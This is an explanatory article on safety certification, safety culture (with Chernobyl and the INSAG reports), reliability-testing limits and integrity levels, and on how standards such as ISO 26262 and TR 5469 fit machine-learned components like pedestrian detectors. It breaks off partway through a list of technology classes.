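# Safety culture and safety certification applied to AI development

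## What are safety certification and safety culture?

Safety certification is a formal statement by an authorised body that a product, process or organisation meets stated safety requirements. Safety culture is the set of shared values and habits that determine how much attention an organisation gives to safety. The nuclear, aviation and car industries rely on both because they build safety-critical systems, whose failure can kill or injure people or do comparable damage. In these industries, an assessor (a person or body independent of the developers) examines the finished machine, how its makers built it and what kind of organisation they are.

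Engineers and regulators now want to know how much of this applies to machine learning, where training on data, rather than rules a programmer wrote, determines how the software behaves. Most of the vocabulary comes from the older industries.

### Hazard, risk and the meaning of "safe"

Safety standards usually define safety as freedom from intolerable risk, because no product is completely incapable of hurting people, which is what "safe" means in everyday speech. *Safety aspects* (2014), a guide for standards writers from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), sets out this definition and the terms it depends on. Harm is injury or damage to people's health, to property or to the environment, and a hazard is a potential source of harm. Risk combines the probability of harm with its severity. The probability depends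 on how exposed people are, whether the hazardous event happens, and whether anyone can avoid or limit the damage. A risk is tolerable if society currently accepts it in the given context.

In a car whose brakes are worked by an electronic controller, one hazard is that the driver presses the pedal and the car does not slow. The risk from this fault is low at walking pace in an empty car park and high on a motorway.

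What counts as safe therefore changes over time. ISO/IEC tell drafters to review the tolerable level of risk when new technology or knowledge makes a lower risk affordable. They hold designers responsible for predictable misuse as well as intended use. They say a designer should first remove the hazard by changing the design, then add guards and protective devices, and only then rely on instructions to the user, because guards can fail and people ignore instructions.

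### Who certifies what

Certification is part of conformity assessment, which means showing that something meets stated requirements. ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2020), the standard vocabulary of the field, includes products, processes, designs, data, claims, persons and organisations among the things that can be assessed. ISO/IEC's DIS 17067, a draft standard on certification schemes, has separate annexes for products and processes, for management systems and for persons. In aviation, for example, an authority certifies the design of an airliner, while a pilot's licence applies to a person. A certificate of one kind does not substitute for another. For instance, a certificate under ISO 9001, the common standard for quality management, covers an organisation's management system but not the goods it sells.

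The vocabulary also classifies assessments by who carries them out. A first party provides the thing being assessed, a second party, such as a purchaser, has an interest in using it, and a third party is independent of the provider and has no interest in using it. A consultant who audits a company on its behalf and under its control still counts as a first party. Strictly, only a third party can certify. Gaia-X's *Certification*, a glossary page from a European data-infrastructure project, reproduces the ISO/IEC definition of certification as "third-party attestation". A first party that vouches for its own product makes a declaration. American car makers do this when they state that their vehicles meet federal safety standards, whereas in the European Union an authority must approve a new type of car before it goes on sale. Neither a certification nor a declaration is a legal guarantee,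 as the companion page, Gaia-X's *Attestation*, notes.

An audit is one way assessors gather evidence. They collect information about a process, product or management system and judge how far it meets requirements, which must be stated beforehand.

### The V-shaped lifecycle

Engineers usually draw traditional development as a V. The team works down the left arm from hazards to code, then up the right arm through tests. Each level of testing checks the specification opposite it. The braking controller example illustrates this with invented figures.

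Before designing anything, the team does a hazard analysis, listing what could go wrong for the car as a whole, such as the brakes not responding to the pedal or coming on when nobody has touched it. The team then judges the risk of each hazard. That risk determines an integrity level, a grade that sets how rigorously everyone must work from then on.

The team derives a system requirement from the first hazard. After the driver presses the pedal, braking force must reach the demanded value within 200 milliseconds, even if one pedal sensor has failed. The design therefore needs more than one sensor. Suppose the designers specify two and have the controller use the higher reading. That protects against the first hazard but worsens the second, because one sensor stuck at its maximum would make the car brake hard when nobody is pressing the pedal. The ISO/IEC guide warns drafters that a measure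 against one risk can create another in this way. A review should catch the problem, so the team moves to three sensors and uses the middle reading, which one faulty sensor cannot shift far.

The software requirement is now precise enough to code. The software must use the middle of the three readings and light a warning lamp if either of the others differs from it by more than 5 per cent for 20 milliseconds. At the bottom of the V, a programmer writes a few dozen lines of code to do this.

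The team then tests the system in stages, working up from the code to the whole car. In unit tests, it feeds the code sets of made-up readings, including absurd ones, and checks that the code outputs the middle value and the lamp goes on. In integration tests, it runs the program on the real controller with real sensors attached and cuts a wire to create a fault. In system tests, it measures whether the full force arrives within 200 milliseconds on a car with one sensor dead. The final stage corresponds to the hazard analysis, and drivers take the car onto wet roads and steep hills to find out whether it stops when people need it to.

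All of these tests but the last are verification, the check that the work meets the requirements set for it. The last is validation, the check that the requirements suit the real use. A controller can pass the one and fail the other. It may hit its 200 milliseconds every time and still brake on the motorway under a driver who rests a foot on the pedal, because nobody wrote a requirement for resting feet. (Certification bodies use the same pair of words for something else. In the ISO/IEC vocabulary, one verifies a claim about what has already happened and validates a claim about an intended future use.)

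Throughout development, the team keeps records that link each hazard to requirements, the requirements to code, and the code to tests, so that an assessor can trace the warning lamp from hazard to tests and back. In many industries the developer also writes a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated setting. The V covers only development, while the full safety lifecycle, the ordered and documented stages from hazard analysis to retirement, also includes operation and repair. When the team updates the software after sale, it returns to whichever level of the V the update affects.

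Three standards set out lifecycles of this kind. IEC 61508 is the general standard for functional safety, the part of safety that depends on electrical, electronic and programmable systems, including their software, responding correctly to hazards. ISO 26262 adapts it to road vehicles. DO-178C lists the objectives that developers of aircraft software must meet, and aviation authorities accept it as a way to show that the software meets airworthiness requirements.

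### Chernobyl and the origin of "safety culture"

A team can produce every document the V-model requires without thinking much about safety. An engineer can sign a test record after only glancing at it, and a manager can let staff know that bad news is unwelcome before a launch. Such a team has a poor safety culture, a term the nuclear industry adopted after the Chernobyl accident.

On 26 April 1986, an explosion destroyed the reactor of Unit 4 at the Chernobyl nuclear power station in Soviet Ukraine. The staff had been testing whether a turbine could supply power as it spun down, until the diesel generators took over. Soviet experts explained the accident at a meeting in Vienna that August, and the International Nuclear Safety Advisory Group (INSAG), which advises the head of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), wrote its report in about a week. The *Summary Report on the Post-Accident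 Review Meeting on the Chernobyl Accident* (1986), known as INSAG-1, largely followed the Soviet account, in which the operators had broken rules, withdrawn most of the control rods and switched off safety systems. INSAG said the root cause was the "human element" and called for better training, audits to guard against complacency, and a "nuclear safety culture" to supplement formal procedures. It also warned that a report written so quickly was unlikely to be right in every detail.

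The phrase became popular before it had a clear definition. Five years later, INSAG defined safety culture in the IAEA's *Safety Culture* (1991), or INSAG-4, as the "assembly of characteristics and attitudes in organizations and individuals" which ensures that nuclear safety issues, as an overriding priority, get "the attention warranted by their significance". Under this definition, people must give each issue attention in proportion to its significance, so they need to be able to tell a serious problem from a trivial one.

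INSAG divided safety culture into two parts. The first is the framework that management provides, which includes a policy that puts safety ahead of production when the two conflict, an internal unit that scrutinises safety practices and reports to senior managers, and incentives that do not reward output alone. The second is how staff at all levels respond, which INSAG summed up as a questioning attitude, a rigorous and prudent approach, and communication. INSAG thought that attitudes, though intangible, leave tangible signs that an outsider can look for, such as whether staff follow procedures even when a quicker method is available. It expected organisations to reply, "But this is what we do already", so it added questions for self-examination.

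By this definition, a plant that neglects safety has no safety culture. Britain's Health and Safety Commission later adopted a neutral definition under which every organisation has a safety culture, good or bad. Both usages are still current, and INSAG itself uses both in one report, which refers to a "lack" of safety culture and to a "deficient" one.

That report was the IAEA's *The Chernobyl Accident* (1992), or INSAG-7. It revised the account of the 1986 accident after two Soviet commissions supplied information that had not been presented at the Vienna meeting. In this type of reactor, the nuclear reaction could speed up when more of the cooling water turned to steam. The emergency shutdown rods took 18 seconds to go in. Because they had graphite sections attached, a rod that started fully withdrawn at first increased the reaction in the lower part of the core. INSAG now thought it most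 likely that the shutdown system itself had triggered the reactor's destruction, though it conceded that nobody may ever know for certain.

Engineers had seen the rod effect at another plant, Ignalina, in 1983. The chief engineering organisation told the operators of similar reactors that it would restrict the full withdrawal of rods. It never did, and the IAEA wrote that "apparently the matter was forgotten". Several of the Chernobyl operators' supposed violations turned out not to be violations. No rule had forbidden sustained operation below 700 megawatts of thermal power, and at low power the normal procedures required staff to disable one of the automatic shutdown triggers that INSAG-1 had blamed them for blocking.

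INSAG-7 shifted blame towards the design of the reactor and the system around it, but still faulted the operators. They had run the reactor with too few rods in the core and, most reprehensibly in INSAG's judgement, had changed the test procedure on the spot. Anatoly Dyatlov, the plant's former deputy chief engineer, rejected even the revised version. In Nuclear Engineering International in 1995, he disputed its account of how the coolant had behaved.

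INSAG-1 called for a safety culture in operating plants. INSAG-7 attributed the accident to a deficient culture across the Soviet design, operating and regulatory organisations, with design and manufacture bearing at least as large a share as operation. This change is important for anyone who wants to apply the idea to developers. INSAG-7's finding was an expert panel's judgement based on reports, not a measurement of the kind staff surveys attempt. The Ignalina episode is still solid support for it, because the designers had the warning three years before the accident and did not act.

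The concept of safety culture soon spread beyond the nuclear industry. In his foreword to the IAEA's *INSAG-15* (2002), the agency's head, Mohamed ElBaradei, called it vital to discussions of safety in many industries. He wrote that engineered safeguards and formal management systems were essential, but that winning the workforce's commitment was equally important.

### Reason's five components

Most later writers use the breakdown of safety culture that the psychologist James Reason gave in his 1997 book on organisational accidents. He described a safety culture as an informed culture that depends on four others: reporting, just, flexible and learning. INSAG-4, published six years earlier, does not use these headings, but it describes practices that fit four of the five.

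In an informed culture, the people who run a system know what currently threatens it. The IAEA's report describes a matching practice, simulator retraining that draws on recent operating experience and on questions staff have raised. Such knowledge depends on a reporting culture, in which people volunteer their errors and near misses. INSAG suggested extending error reports to mistakes with no apparent consequences, which nobody would otherwise hear about. In a learning culture, the plant acts on these reports by analysing each significant event with the staff concerned and later checking that somebody made the corrections. Flexible culture, which has no clear counterpart in INSAG-4, was Reason's term for one in which authority passes to whoever has the relevant expertise when events move fast, whatever their rank. The standard example is the flight deck of an American aircraft carrier, where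 even the most junior sailor can stop operations on seeing a danger.

Just culture is the hardest to get right, and the others depend on it, because people who expect punishment do not report. It lets staff report honest mistakes without punishment, while recklessness still brings sanctions. Under INSAG-4, managers should treat errors mainly as a source of experience, keep discipline for repeated deficiency or gross negligence, and never apply sanctions in a way that encourages people to hide mistakes. It is difficult to decide which acts deserve punishment and who should make that judgment. Reason recommended a substitution test, which is to ask whether a colleague with the same training and information would have done the same in that situation. If so, blaming the individual achieves little. In July 1987 a Soviet court sentenced six men over Chernobyl, including Dyatlov, to between two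 and ten years in labour camps. INSAG published its correction of the list of violations more than five years later, in November 1992.

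## Why do certifiers examine the development process as well as the product?

Certifiers examine how engineers built a system because the most dangerous uses require a very low failure rate. Even if the finished product passes every test, no practical amount of testing can provide enough statistical evidence that its failure rate is that low.

### How long a failure-free test must last

Suppose a system fails at a constant average rate of r failures per hour. The chance that it runs for T hours without a failure is then exp(−rT). A regulator wants evidence that r is below some limit r0. If r were r0 or higher, the chance of a failure-free test lasting T hours would be at most exp(−r0T). Setting this limit to 5 per cent gives T = ln(20)/r0, or about 3/r0 hours. A failure-free test of that length shows at 95 per cent confidence that r is below r0. If one failure occurs during the test, the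 required test length rises to about 4.7/r0 hours.

The best-known target, for civil airliners, is less than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours of operation. Three billion hours of testing would take about 342,000 years with a single test unit, or 342 years with a thousand units running day and night. The target is still reasonable. Littlewood and Strigini (1993) note in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* that a system that only just meets it has about a one in ten chance of failing catastrophically somewhere in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft over 30 years. Each aircraft carries many such systems.

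Road deaths are rare per mile. *Driving to Safety*, a RAND Corporation report (Kalra and Paddock, 2016), uses the American rate for 2013, 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. To show with 95 per cent confidence that self-driving cars do no worse, a developer would have to drive them 275 million miles without a death. This would take a fleet of 100 cars about 12.5 years, running around the clock at 25 miles an hour. Measuring the death rate to within 20 per cent would take far longer, because the developer would have to wait for about 96 deaths. At the human rate, that means 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years for the same fleet. Injuries and ordinary crashes are common enough that a few million miles could be sufficient.

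In a mailing-list exchange in December 2025, the software engineering writer Derek Jones called the 400-year figure silly because 100,000 cars, each driven for an hour a day, 250 days a year, would cover the distance in 14 years. Strigini (2025), in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, replied that Kalra and Paddock were considering whether to allow mass use at all. A fleet of 100,000 cars can show that a model has been safe, but only after the public has been exposed to the risk.

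### Why debugging and backup programs don't remove the limit

In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Butler and Finelli of NASA looked for ways around the limit and found none that worked. One idea is to fix each bug that testing exposes and extrapolate from the improvement. They applied this to data from a program whose chance of failing on a given input fell from 98 per cent to under 0.1 per cent as testers removed six bugs. If that trend continued, the program would need 23 fixes to reach their target of one failure in a billion ten-hour missions, and finding the 23rd bug alone would take about 340,000 years.

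The bugs that cause frequent failures turn up early, and the rest are very hard to find. Littlewood and Strigini cite data on some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in roughly 5,000 years of running.

Another idea is to have three teams write the same program separately and use the majority's answer. If each version failed on one input in a million, independently of the others, two would fail together on only about three inputs in a trillion. But programmers tend to make mistakes on the same difficult inputs. John Knight and Nancy Leveson ran 27 versions of a program on a million inputs and found far more joint failures than they would have found if the versions failed independently. Separate versions still help, but to find out how much they help at very low failure rates, engineers would have to measure how often the versions fail together,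 which requires the same impossibly long test.

### What a clean test should do to an assessor's beliefs

Littlewood and Strigini also used Bayesian reasoning to work out how much a test should change an assessor's mind. If an assessor starts with no opinion about the failure rate and watches a system run for t0 hours without failing, the probability that it survives another t hours is, on their analysis, t0/(t0 + t). After a thousand hours without failure, the assessor should give it an even chance of surviving the next thousand, but only about a one in a thousand chance of surviving the next million.

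They concede that this model of ignorance is unrealistic, so they also worked through an assessor with real prior beliefs. The system must have an even chance of running for a million hours, and the test lasts a thousand. In one of their solutions, the assessor can accept the system after the test only if they had already given it a 46 per cent chance of surviving a million hours, so the test adds four percentage points. Almost all of the assessor's confidence has to come from something other than the test, and the way the engineers worked is an obvious source.

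Prior confidence in a system's safety can greatly reduce the testing it needs, but only if that confidence is justified. Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, give a formula for combining limited prior knowledge with road tests, using the most pessimistic interpretation of that knowledge. For example, an assessor might already be 90 per cent sure that a self-driving car's death rate is at most a hundredth of the human rate. By their formula, this assessor needs about 69 million miles without a death, rather than 275 million, to be 95 per cent sure that the car is no worse than human drivers.

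### How integrity levels turn risk into working methods

Standards deal with the problem through integrity levels. The general standard, IEC 61508, has four safety integrity levels (SILs), each with a band of permitted failure rates. The bands below are for functions in continuous or frequent use. The last column applies the 3/r0 rule to the upper end of each band, with one unit on test.

| Level | Dangerous failures per hour | Failure-free test needed |
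|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ | 34 years |
| SIL 2 | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ | 342 years |
| SIL 3 | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ | 3,420 years |
| SIL 4 | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ | 34,200 years |

Some functions, such as the emergency shutdown of a reactor, act only when something else goes wrong. The standard requires their probability of failure on demand to be below one in ten at SIL 1 and below one in 10,000 at SIL 4.

Engineers can use component failure data to estimate how often hardware will wear out. Software fails because somebody made a mistake in specifying, designing or coding it, and component data doesn't cover such mistakes. For software, the safety integrity level (SIL) therefore determines how strictly the team must work. At higher levels, IEC 61508 strongly recommends more techniques and requires a more independent assessor. It highly recommends statistical testing for SIL 4 software. However, *Software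 Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, a paper from Britain's Safety-Critical Systems Club, points out that the standard also recognises how hard it is to demonstrate ultra-high reliability that way. Aviation's DO-178C similarly requires developers to meet 71 objectives for software whose failure could be catastrophic and 26 for software whose failure would be minor.

ISO 26262, the car industry's version of IEC 61508, grades hazards from A to D by automotive safety integrity level (ASIL), where D is the strictest. The team rates each hazard in a particular driving situation for severity (S0 to S3), exposure (E0 to E4) and controllability (C0 to C3). Take the brakes that don't respond to the pedal, this time on a motorway:

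- Severity is S3, because a crash at that speed could easily kill.
- Exposure is E4, because cars spend more than a tenth of their running time in such conditions.
- Controllability is C3, because fewer than nine in ten drivers could avoid the harm.

When none of the ratings is zero, the standard's table is equivalent to adding them. A total of 10 gives ASIL D, 9 gives C, 8 gives B and 7 gives A, while anything lower needs only ordinary quality management. The motorway case scores 10. At walking pace in an empty car park, the same fault might rate S1 and C1, because injuries would be light and nearly any driver could stop with the parking brake. Even at E4, the total would be 6. The team must develop the braking function to the level required by the worst case, which is ASIL D. The ratings are judgements, and if a team thought drivers were slightly more able to control the fault on the motorway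 and chose C2, the result would be ASIL C.

### Does following the process make the failure rate low?

The weak step in this scheme is inferring software's reliability from how it was developed. Even if a team proves that it used every method recommended for SIL 4, that doesn't prove its software fails less than once in 100 million hours, because nobody has measured how using those methods relates to the failure rate.

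When Littlewood and Strigini returned to the subject in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), they called it "astonishing" that users of IEC 61508 still disagreed about what building to a given SIL implies about the finished system. They found little hard evidence that the recommended practices improve the chances of success. Nobody was collecting even basic data, such as how often a property that engineers had "proved" turned out to be false.

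A development method's past success is weaker evidence than one might expect that its next product will meet its target. According to a 1993 paper, if a method has worked n times out of n, an assessor with no other information should put the chance of success next time at (n + 1)/(n + 2). After ten successes that is 11/12, which leaves a one in twelve chance that the next product misses its target. The calculation also assumes that the next project resembles the earlier ones and that all ten earlier products are known to have met their targets. For a target of one failure in a billion hours, confirming this could take decades of service.

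Careful reviews and proofs aim to remove faults altogether, so they are evidence about how likely the software is to have no dangerous faults. They don't directly support a failure rate such as 10⁻⁸ per hour. Littlewood and Strigini wanted assessors to state that likelihood and the failure rate separately.

Their harshest criticism was of DO-178B, the predecessor of DO-178C. They took its position to be that aircraft software needs a very low failure probability, but that since nobody can prove this, authorities will use "some other, insufficient method of certification". They reported that some people called this a caricature. *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* (Ashmore, 2014) adds a more practical objection from Britain's defence laboratory. Engineers can quantify software reliability in some cases, where a developer who merely follows the standard may miss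 chances to reduce risk.

Others have used Littlewood and Strigini's own argument to defend DO-178B, saying that if nobody can demonstrate a failure rate as low as one in a billion hours, authorities are right to certify without such a demonstration. Aviation's record is a stronger defence. Airliners have relied on flight-control software since the 1980s, and investigators have very rarely traced a fatal crash to code that departed from its requirements. In the Boeing 737 MAX crashes of 2018 and 2019, the flight-control software correctly followed a dangerous specification. DO-178C mainly governs whether code meets its requirements, so those crashes are weak evidence against it on that point, though they do show how much safety depends on work outside the standard.

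The record is good evidence that aviation's practices work as a whole. It is much weaker evidence for any single practice, because airliners also have backup systems, trained pilots and designs that change gradually from one model to the next. The record is also known only in hindsight. Strigini said in the 2025 exchange that it is difficult to tell at certification time whether a new type will do as well, or will be one of the rare ones that kill many passengers before engineers fix the design.

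### Asking less of the software, and arguing the case

One alternative is to design the wider system so that it doesn't depend on ultra-reliable software. In the early 1990s, guidelines for Britain's nuclear industry barred safety analyses from assuming a failure probability lower than one in 10,000 demands for safety-critical software. By the rule of three, about 30,000 realistic test demands without a failure would support that figure, and running that many is feasible. Separate safety mechanisms have to supply the rest of the protection.

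Another is the safety case, in which the regulator sets a goal instead of prescribing methods, and the developer must argue that this particular system meets it. *Software for Dependable Systems* (2007), a report by an expert committee of the US National Research Council, recommended this kind of approach, built on explicit claims, evidence and expertise. For the braking controller, the top claim might be that no single sensor fault can stop the car from braking. Narrower claims about the sensors, the wiring and the code would support it, each with its own test results or analysis. An assessor could then object that all three sensors share a power supply. In Assurance 2.0, such objections are called defeaters, and the developer must answer them or openly accept the remaining risk. *A Scalable Framework for Safety Assurance of Self-Driving Vehicles* (Chen, Elizebeth and colleagues, 2025) applies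 this method to cars.

A safety case exposes the inference from good practice to low risk better than a checklist does, because the developer has to write the inference down and defend it. But it doesn't supply the missing evidence, and a developer can write one to justify decisions already made. A standard can also combine the two approaches. ISO 26262 prescribes a process and requires a safety case that uses process records as part of its evidence.

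### The limit applies to learned software too

The 3/r0 rule does not depend on how the software was made, so a neural network that must fail less than once in a billion hours needs the same three billion hours of failure-free testing as a program written by hand.

For learned software, the other sources of confidence are also weaker. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, explain that testing is insufficient when the stakes are very high, so traditional assurance depends on a thorough understanding of how critical components work inside. They describe near-complete understanding as infeasible for machine learning. The National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion about verification. A learned component's training data serve as its specification, which is always incomplete because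 no data set covers every possible input. Mathematical methods of proof don't scale to large networks. Engineers therefore have to rely on testing, even though its limits are why they began examining the process.

The assumption of a constant failure rate is also harder to defend. A vision system trained in good weather may fail more often in snow, and retraining it produces a different system, so the earlier test hours only partly apply. Cheap computing makes it possible to simulate billions of miles, but Littlewood and Strigini warned that confidence in simulated testing in general depends on whether the simulator and the checks on its results are trustworthy.

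Zhao and colleagues suggest getting some of the prior confidence from parts of the car that don't learn. A simple monitor that brings the car to a safe stop might not need machine learning, so engineers could verify it by conventional methods.

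## Which parts of the traditional lifecycle fail for machine learning?

Machine learning disrupts the traditional lifecycle mainly at the bottom of the V, where engineers turn requirements into code. The steps for the car as a whole mostly still work. In a pedestrian detector, for example, a camera sends images to a neural network, a program whose behaviour depends on millions of numbers called weights. The network draws a box around each person it finds, and ordinary software applies the brakes if a box lies in the car's path. A training program adjusted the weights until the network's boxes matched the ones people had drawn on a large set of street photographs.

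### Hazard analysis

The team can analyse hazards as it did for the braking controller. The detector might miss a pedestrian, or it might detect one who isn't there and make the car brake hard in front of a lorry. The severity, exposure and controllability ratings don't depend on how the team built the software. Salay, Queiroz and Czarnecki (2017) point out in *An Analysis of ISO 26262* that learned software has its own kinds of fault, such as a badly chosen training set, but that these all lead to the familiar failure of a wrong output for some input. Existing methods of failure analysis deal with that kind of failure.

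ISO 26262 leaves a gap because it counts something as a hazard only if a malfunction causes it. A driver who trusts a pedestrian detector too much and stops watching the road is in danger even when everything works. A detector that misses a man carrying a mattress may not have malfunctioned, because it is doing what its training led it to do. A companion standard, ISO 21448, covers performance limits and foreseeable misuse. Salay and Czarnecki (2018) noted in *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software* that the draft of this standard dealt with hazards and vehicle tests but not with how engineers should develop the software.

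### Requirements

It is easy to write the top-level requirement that the detector must identify pedestrians so that the car can avoid them. The next step is to refine that requirement into precise rules. The team could refine "brake when asked" into a rule about the middle of three sensor readings, but nobody can do the same for "pedestrian". A definition based on two legs and an upright posture leaves out a wheelchair user, a child crouching to pick up a ball and anyone half hidden by a van. Salay and colleagues cite psychological research suggesting that rules capture such categories only in part, and that people also need examples.

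The training photographs stand in for the missing definition, but they can't cover every scene. For scenes they don't cover, engineers rely on what the National Academies describe as a form of smoothness, meaning that a scene partway between two training examples should get a response partway between theirs. A network can also learn a pattern that holds in the photographs but not in the world. For example, one system for telling bears from dogs relied on snow in the background. Good results on the training photographs don't count as verification, because training fits the network to them.

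Engineers use machine learning for perception because they can't write a complete specification, so a standard that requires a complete specification excludes machine learning where it is most useful. Salay and colleagues proposed requiring conventional programming wherever engineers can specify a function fully, and partial specifications elsewhere. For example, a rule that pedestrians are less than nine feet tall would let a car discard some false detections, although such rules only catch errors that somebody anticipated.

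### Traceability

An assessor could trace the braking controller's warning lamp from a hazard to a requirement to specific lines of code. For the detector, the assessor could trace a requirement only as far as the network, because engineers generally can't identify the weights that implement "detect wheelchair users".

This is a practical problem as well as a gap in the records. ISO and IEC discuss it in TR 5469, which the Bureau of Indian Standards adopted unchanged as *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024). Engineers normally give each hazard its own countermeasures and try to keep these from interfering with each other, so that they can test each one separately. But if the team adds 5,000 photos of wheelchair users to the training set, it can't isolate their effect on the network, and the photos may make the detector worse at spotting children at night.

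TR 5469 nevertheless lists traceability among the techniques that apply to AI, because the links it lists are mostly between documents, for example from safety requirements to the architecture, or from a design specification to a test plan. Those links can still be made for machine learning, but the link from a requirement to the part of the network that meets it is missing.

Aviation engineers came to a similar view. In April 2021, a joint committee of SAE International and EUROCAE, which write technical standards for the industry, published a statement of concerns (AIR6988 / ER-022). SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a presentation to American regulators, summarises the gaps the statement identified. Existing standards assume that engineers work from requirements and models, but learned software is built from data. They also assume that people design software in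 a form others can understand and audit, and that source code traces back to functional requirements. The design of learned software is hard for people to understand, and its details don't trace directly to the functions it must perform.

The committee kept aviation's system-level standards and began writing a new one for machine-learned components. As of August 2025, the draft went no higher than level C on aviation's A-to-E scale, so it excluded functions whose failure could be catastrophic or hazardous.

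### Structural coverage and review by reading

Structural coverage measures how much of a program's code the tests have run. It is informative for the braking controller because the code that picks the middle reading takes different paths depending on which sensor reads highest, so the team must test each case to reach full coverage.

The detector's code mostly multiplies and adds, in the same order for every image. Testing it on a photograph of a blank wall would run almost every line, so the team could report nearly 100 per cent code coverage after a test that showed almost nothing about how well the detector finds pedestrians. According to TR 5469, the structure of ordinary software corresponds to some degree to the structure of the problem, so tests that cover one tend to cover the other. Most learned software lacks this correspondence.

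Salay and Czarnecki thought other measures could serve the same purpose. One candidate is the share of the network's neurons that the tests activate, though activating a neuron does not necessarily mean testing a distinct situation on the road.

Review by reading suffers even more. A colleague who reads the braking code can notice that it uses the highest reading instead of the middle one, but the detector consists of millions of numbers that a colleague can't interpret. If people could follow how the network detects pedestrians, a reviewer could spot bad logic even without a specification, because people already know a lot about pedestrians.

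Salay and Czarnecki estimated what share of ISO 26262's verification and testing methods would still apply given each obstacle. They gave double weight to methods that the standard highly recommends and averaged the results over the four ASILs.

| Situation | Verification methods that still apply | Testing methods that still apply |
|---|---|---|
| No specification, but people can interpret the software | 50% | 52% |
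| Specification exists, but people can't interpret the software | 26% | 97% |

If the detector's team has no specification beyond its photographs, it faces both obstacles. It can't do better than the lower figure in each column, so at most about a quarter of the verification methods and half of the testing methods would remain. The scores depend on the researchers' judgement of which methods apply, and the weights reflect the standard's advice, not any measured effect on accidents. Testing scores well in the second row because most tests only compare outputs with the right answers, but testing alone can't demonstrate very low failure rates.

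### Training tools and retraining

Standards also cover whether developers can trust their tools. A compiler, which translates source code into instructions for the processor, can introduce errors into correct code if it is faulty. Engineers can look for these errors by comparing the compiler's output with the source, but they cannot check a training program this way because nobody wrote down the behaviour it produces.

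TR 5469 describes certified tools as hard to obtain for AI because developers typically use off-the-shelf software. It distinguishes between training a network and running it. Developers may train with the widely used package TensorFlow, but TensorRT, which converts the trained network into the version that runs in the product, is certified. A fault in the training software does harm by making the network worse. Tests may expose that, but they will miss it if the damage affects only rare scenes that the test photographs don't include.

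When a programmer changes one module of a conventional program, the team works out which other modules the change could affect, retests those and keeps its evidence for the rest. Evidence about a neural network is harder to reuse. As Salay and colleagues explain, many very different sets of weights may perform about equally well, so a second training run on the same photographs may produce a different set. A slightly different collection of photographs can change the network's internal structure arbitrarily. Under TR 5469, developers should still re-verify any module they change, which after retraining means the whole detector.

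Models are also likely to need frequent retraining. The National Academies describe streets as an open world, where cars will keep encountering things that were absent from their training data. For instance, a detector trained before electric scooters became common would have had few examples of people riding them in its training data. Developers therefore have to keep finding such cases, collecting examples and retraining.

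### Architecture, configuration control and hardware

Outside the network, engineers can work much as before. The system architecture still divides the car into parts with defined interfaces, and one part can still guard against the failure of another. Salay and colleagues suggest using several pedestrian recognisers with different models and training sets, so that disagreement between them signals a possible error. Knight and Leveson's experiment with 27 versions of a program gives reason for caution, since two networks may well miss the same barely visible pedestrian. The National Academies raise another difficulty. A car must detect when it has left its operational design domain, the stated conditions in which it is meant to work. If it relies on a learned vision component to recognise fog, that check will make mistakes too.

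These protections depend on the car having separate parts. Some developers have instead trained a single network to turn camera images directly into steering commands. Such a network has no stable internal parts that engineers can specify and test separately. Salay and colleagues recommended that ISO 26262 allow machine learning only within individual components.

Configuration control, which means recording which version of everything went into a product, also carries over to machine learning. The team has more to track, including the photographs, their labels and the training settings.

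Existing theory still covers hardware faults in machine learning systems. A memory fault can corrupt a network's output just as it can any other program's, and TR 5469 refers engineers to existing lists of hardware faults. SAE International and EUROCAE also treat graphics processors, sensors and memory as ordinary hardware that fails at random. Some of the detector's software is conventional too. People wrote the libraries that multiply and add, so engineers can review and test them in the usual way.

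### How much of ISO 26262 still applies

In their 2017 analysis, Salay and colleagues counted 75 software techniques in the 2011 edition of ISO 26262. Of these, 34 apply to individual units of software and the rest to the architecture. The researchers assumed that developers would use machine learning only within units, and sorted the 34 into three groups:

- Some apply directly. Most of these treat the unit as a black box, such as testing it with extreme inputs. Deliberately introducing faults also works, because engineers can break a network's connections or change its weights at random.
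- Some need adapting, such as the walk-through, in which reviewers go through the code step by step.
- About 40 per cent, or roughly 14 techniques, don't apply at all because they concern program code. One is a rule against using the same variable name more than once.

The 40 per cent figure doesn't measure lost safety. A network has no variable names that people could confuse. The standard also favours one style of programming, which makes it hard to accept even some mature ways of writing ordinary software. But the naming rule exists to help people understand code and find bugs, and developers of a network still need some way to understand it and find its faults. Salay and colleagues suggested that the standard require the purpose of each technique, such as clarity, and let developers choose how to achieve it.

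Most of the highly recommended techniques in ISO 26262 that apply directly to machine learning do so at the lower automotive safety integrity levels (ASILs), while a detector that triggers emergency braking may need a high one. In their 2018 report, Salay and Czarnecki counted 83 methods, extended the analysis to every software requirement in the standard, and proposed new requirements for data and training. Imrie, Stefanakos and colleagues still cite that work in *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (2025) when they say conventional standards have failed to address learned software.

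The National Academies concluded that the V-model needs to change, but also that current learned components themselves fall short of safety-critical standards. Training usually minimises the average error, which lets a network do badly on rare cases. For example, if one pedestrian in a thousand uses a wheelchair and a pedestrian detector misses half of the wheelchair users, that adds only 0.05 percentage points to its overall miss rate. The National Academies want developers to redesign these components so that they keep a verified level of accuracy throughout their operating conditions.

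The expert committee also found that engineers can't fully check a component's ability to recognise unfamiliar objects before deployment, because nobody knows whether the unfamiliar objects used in testing resemble those it will encounter later. These conclusions are about the technology in general, so they don't establish how any particular detector performs.

### Which AI can meet existing standards?

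According to TR 5469, mature functional-safety standards don't cover AI, and some explicitly forbid it. The report offers an example of a scheme for deciding what to do in each case, with three classes of technology:

- **Class I:** Developers can build and review the technology using existing functional-safety standards. A simple formula whose values engineers set by hand could qualify.
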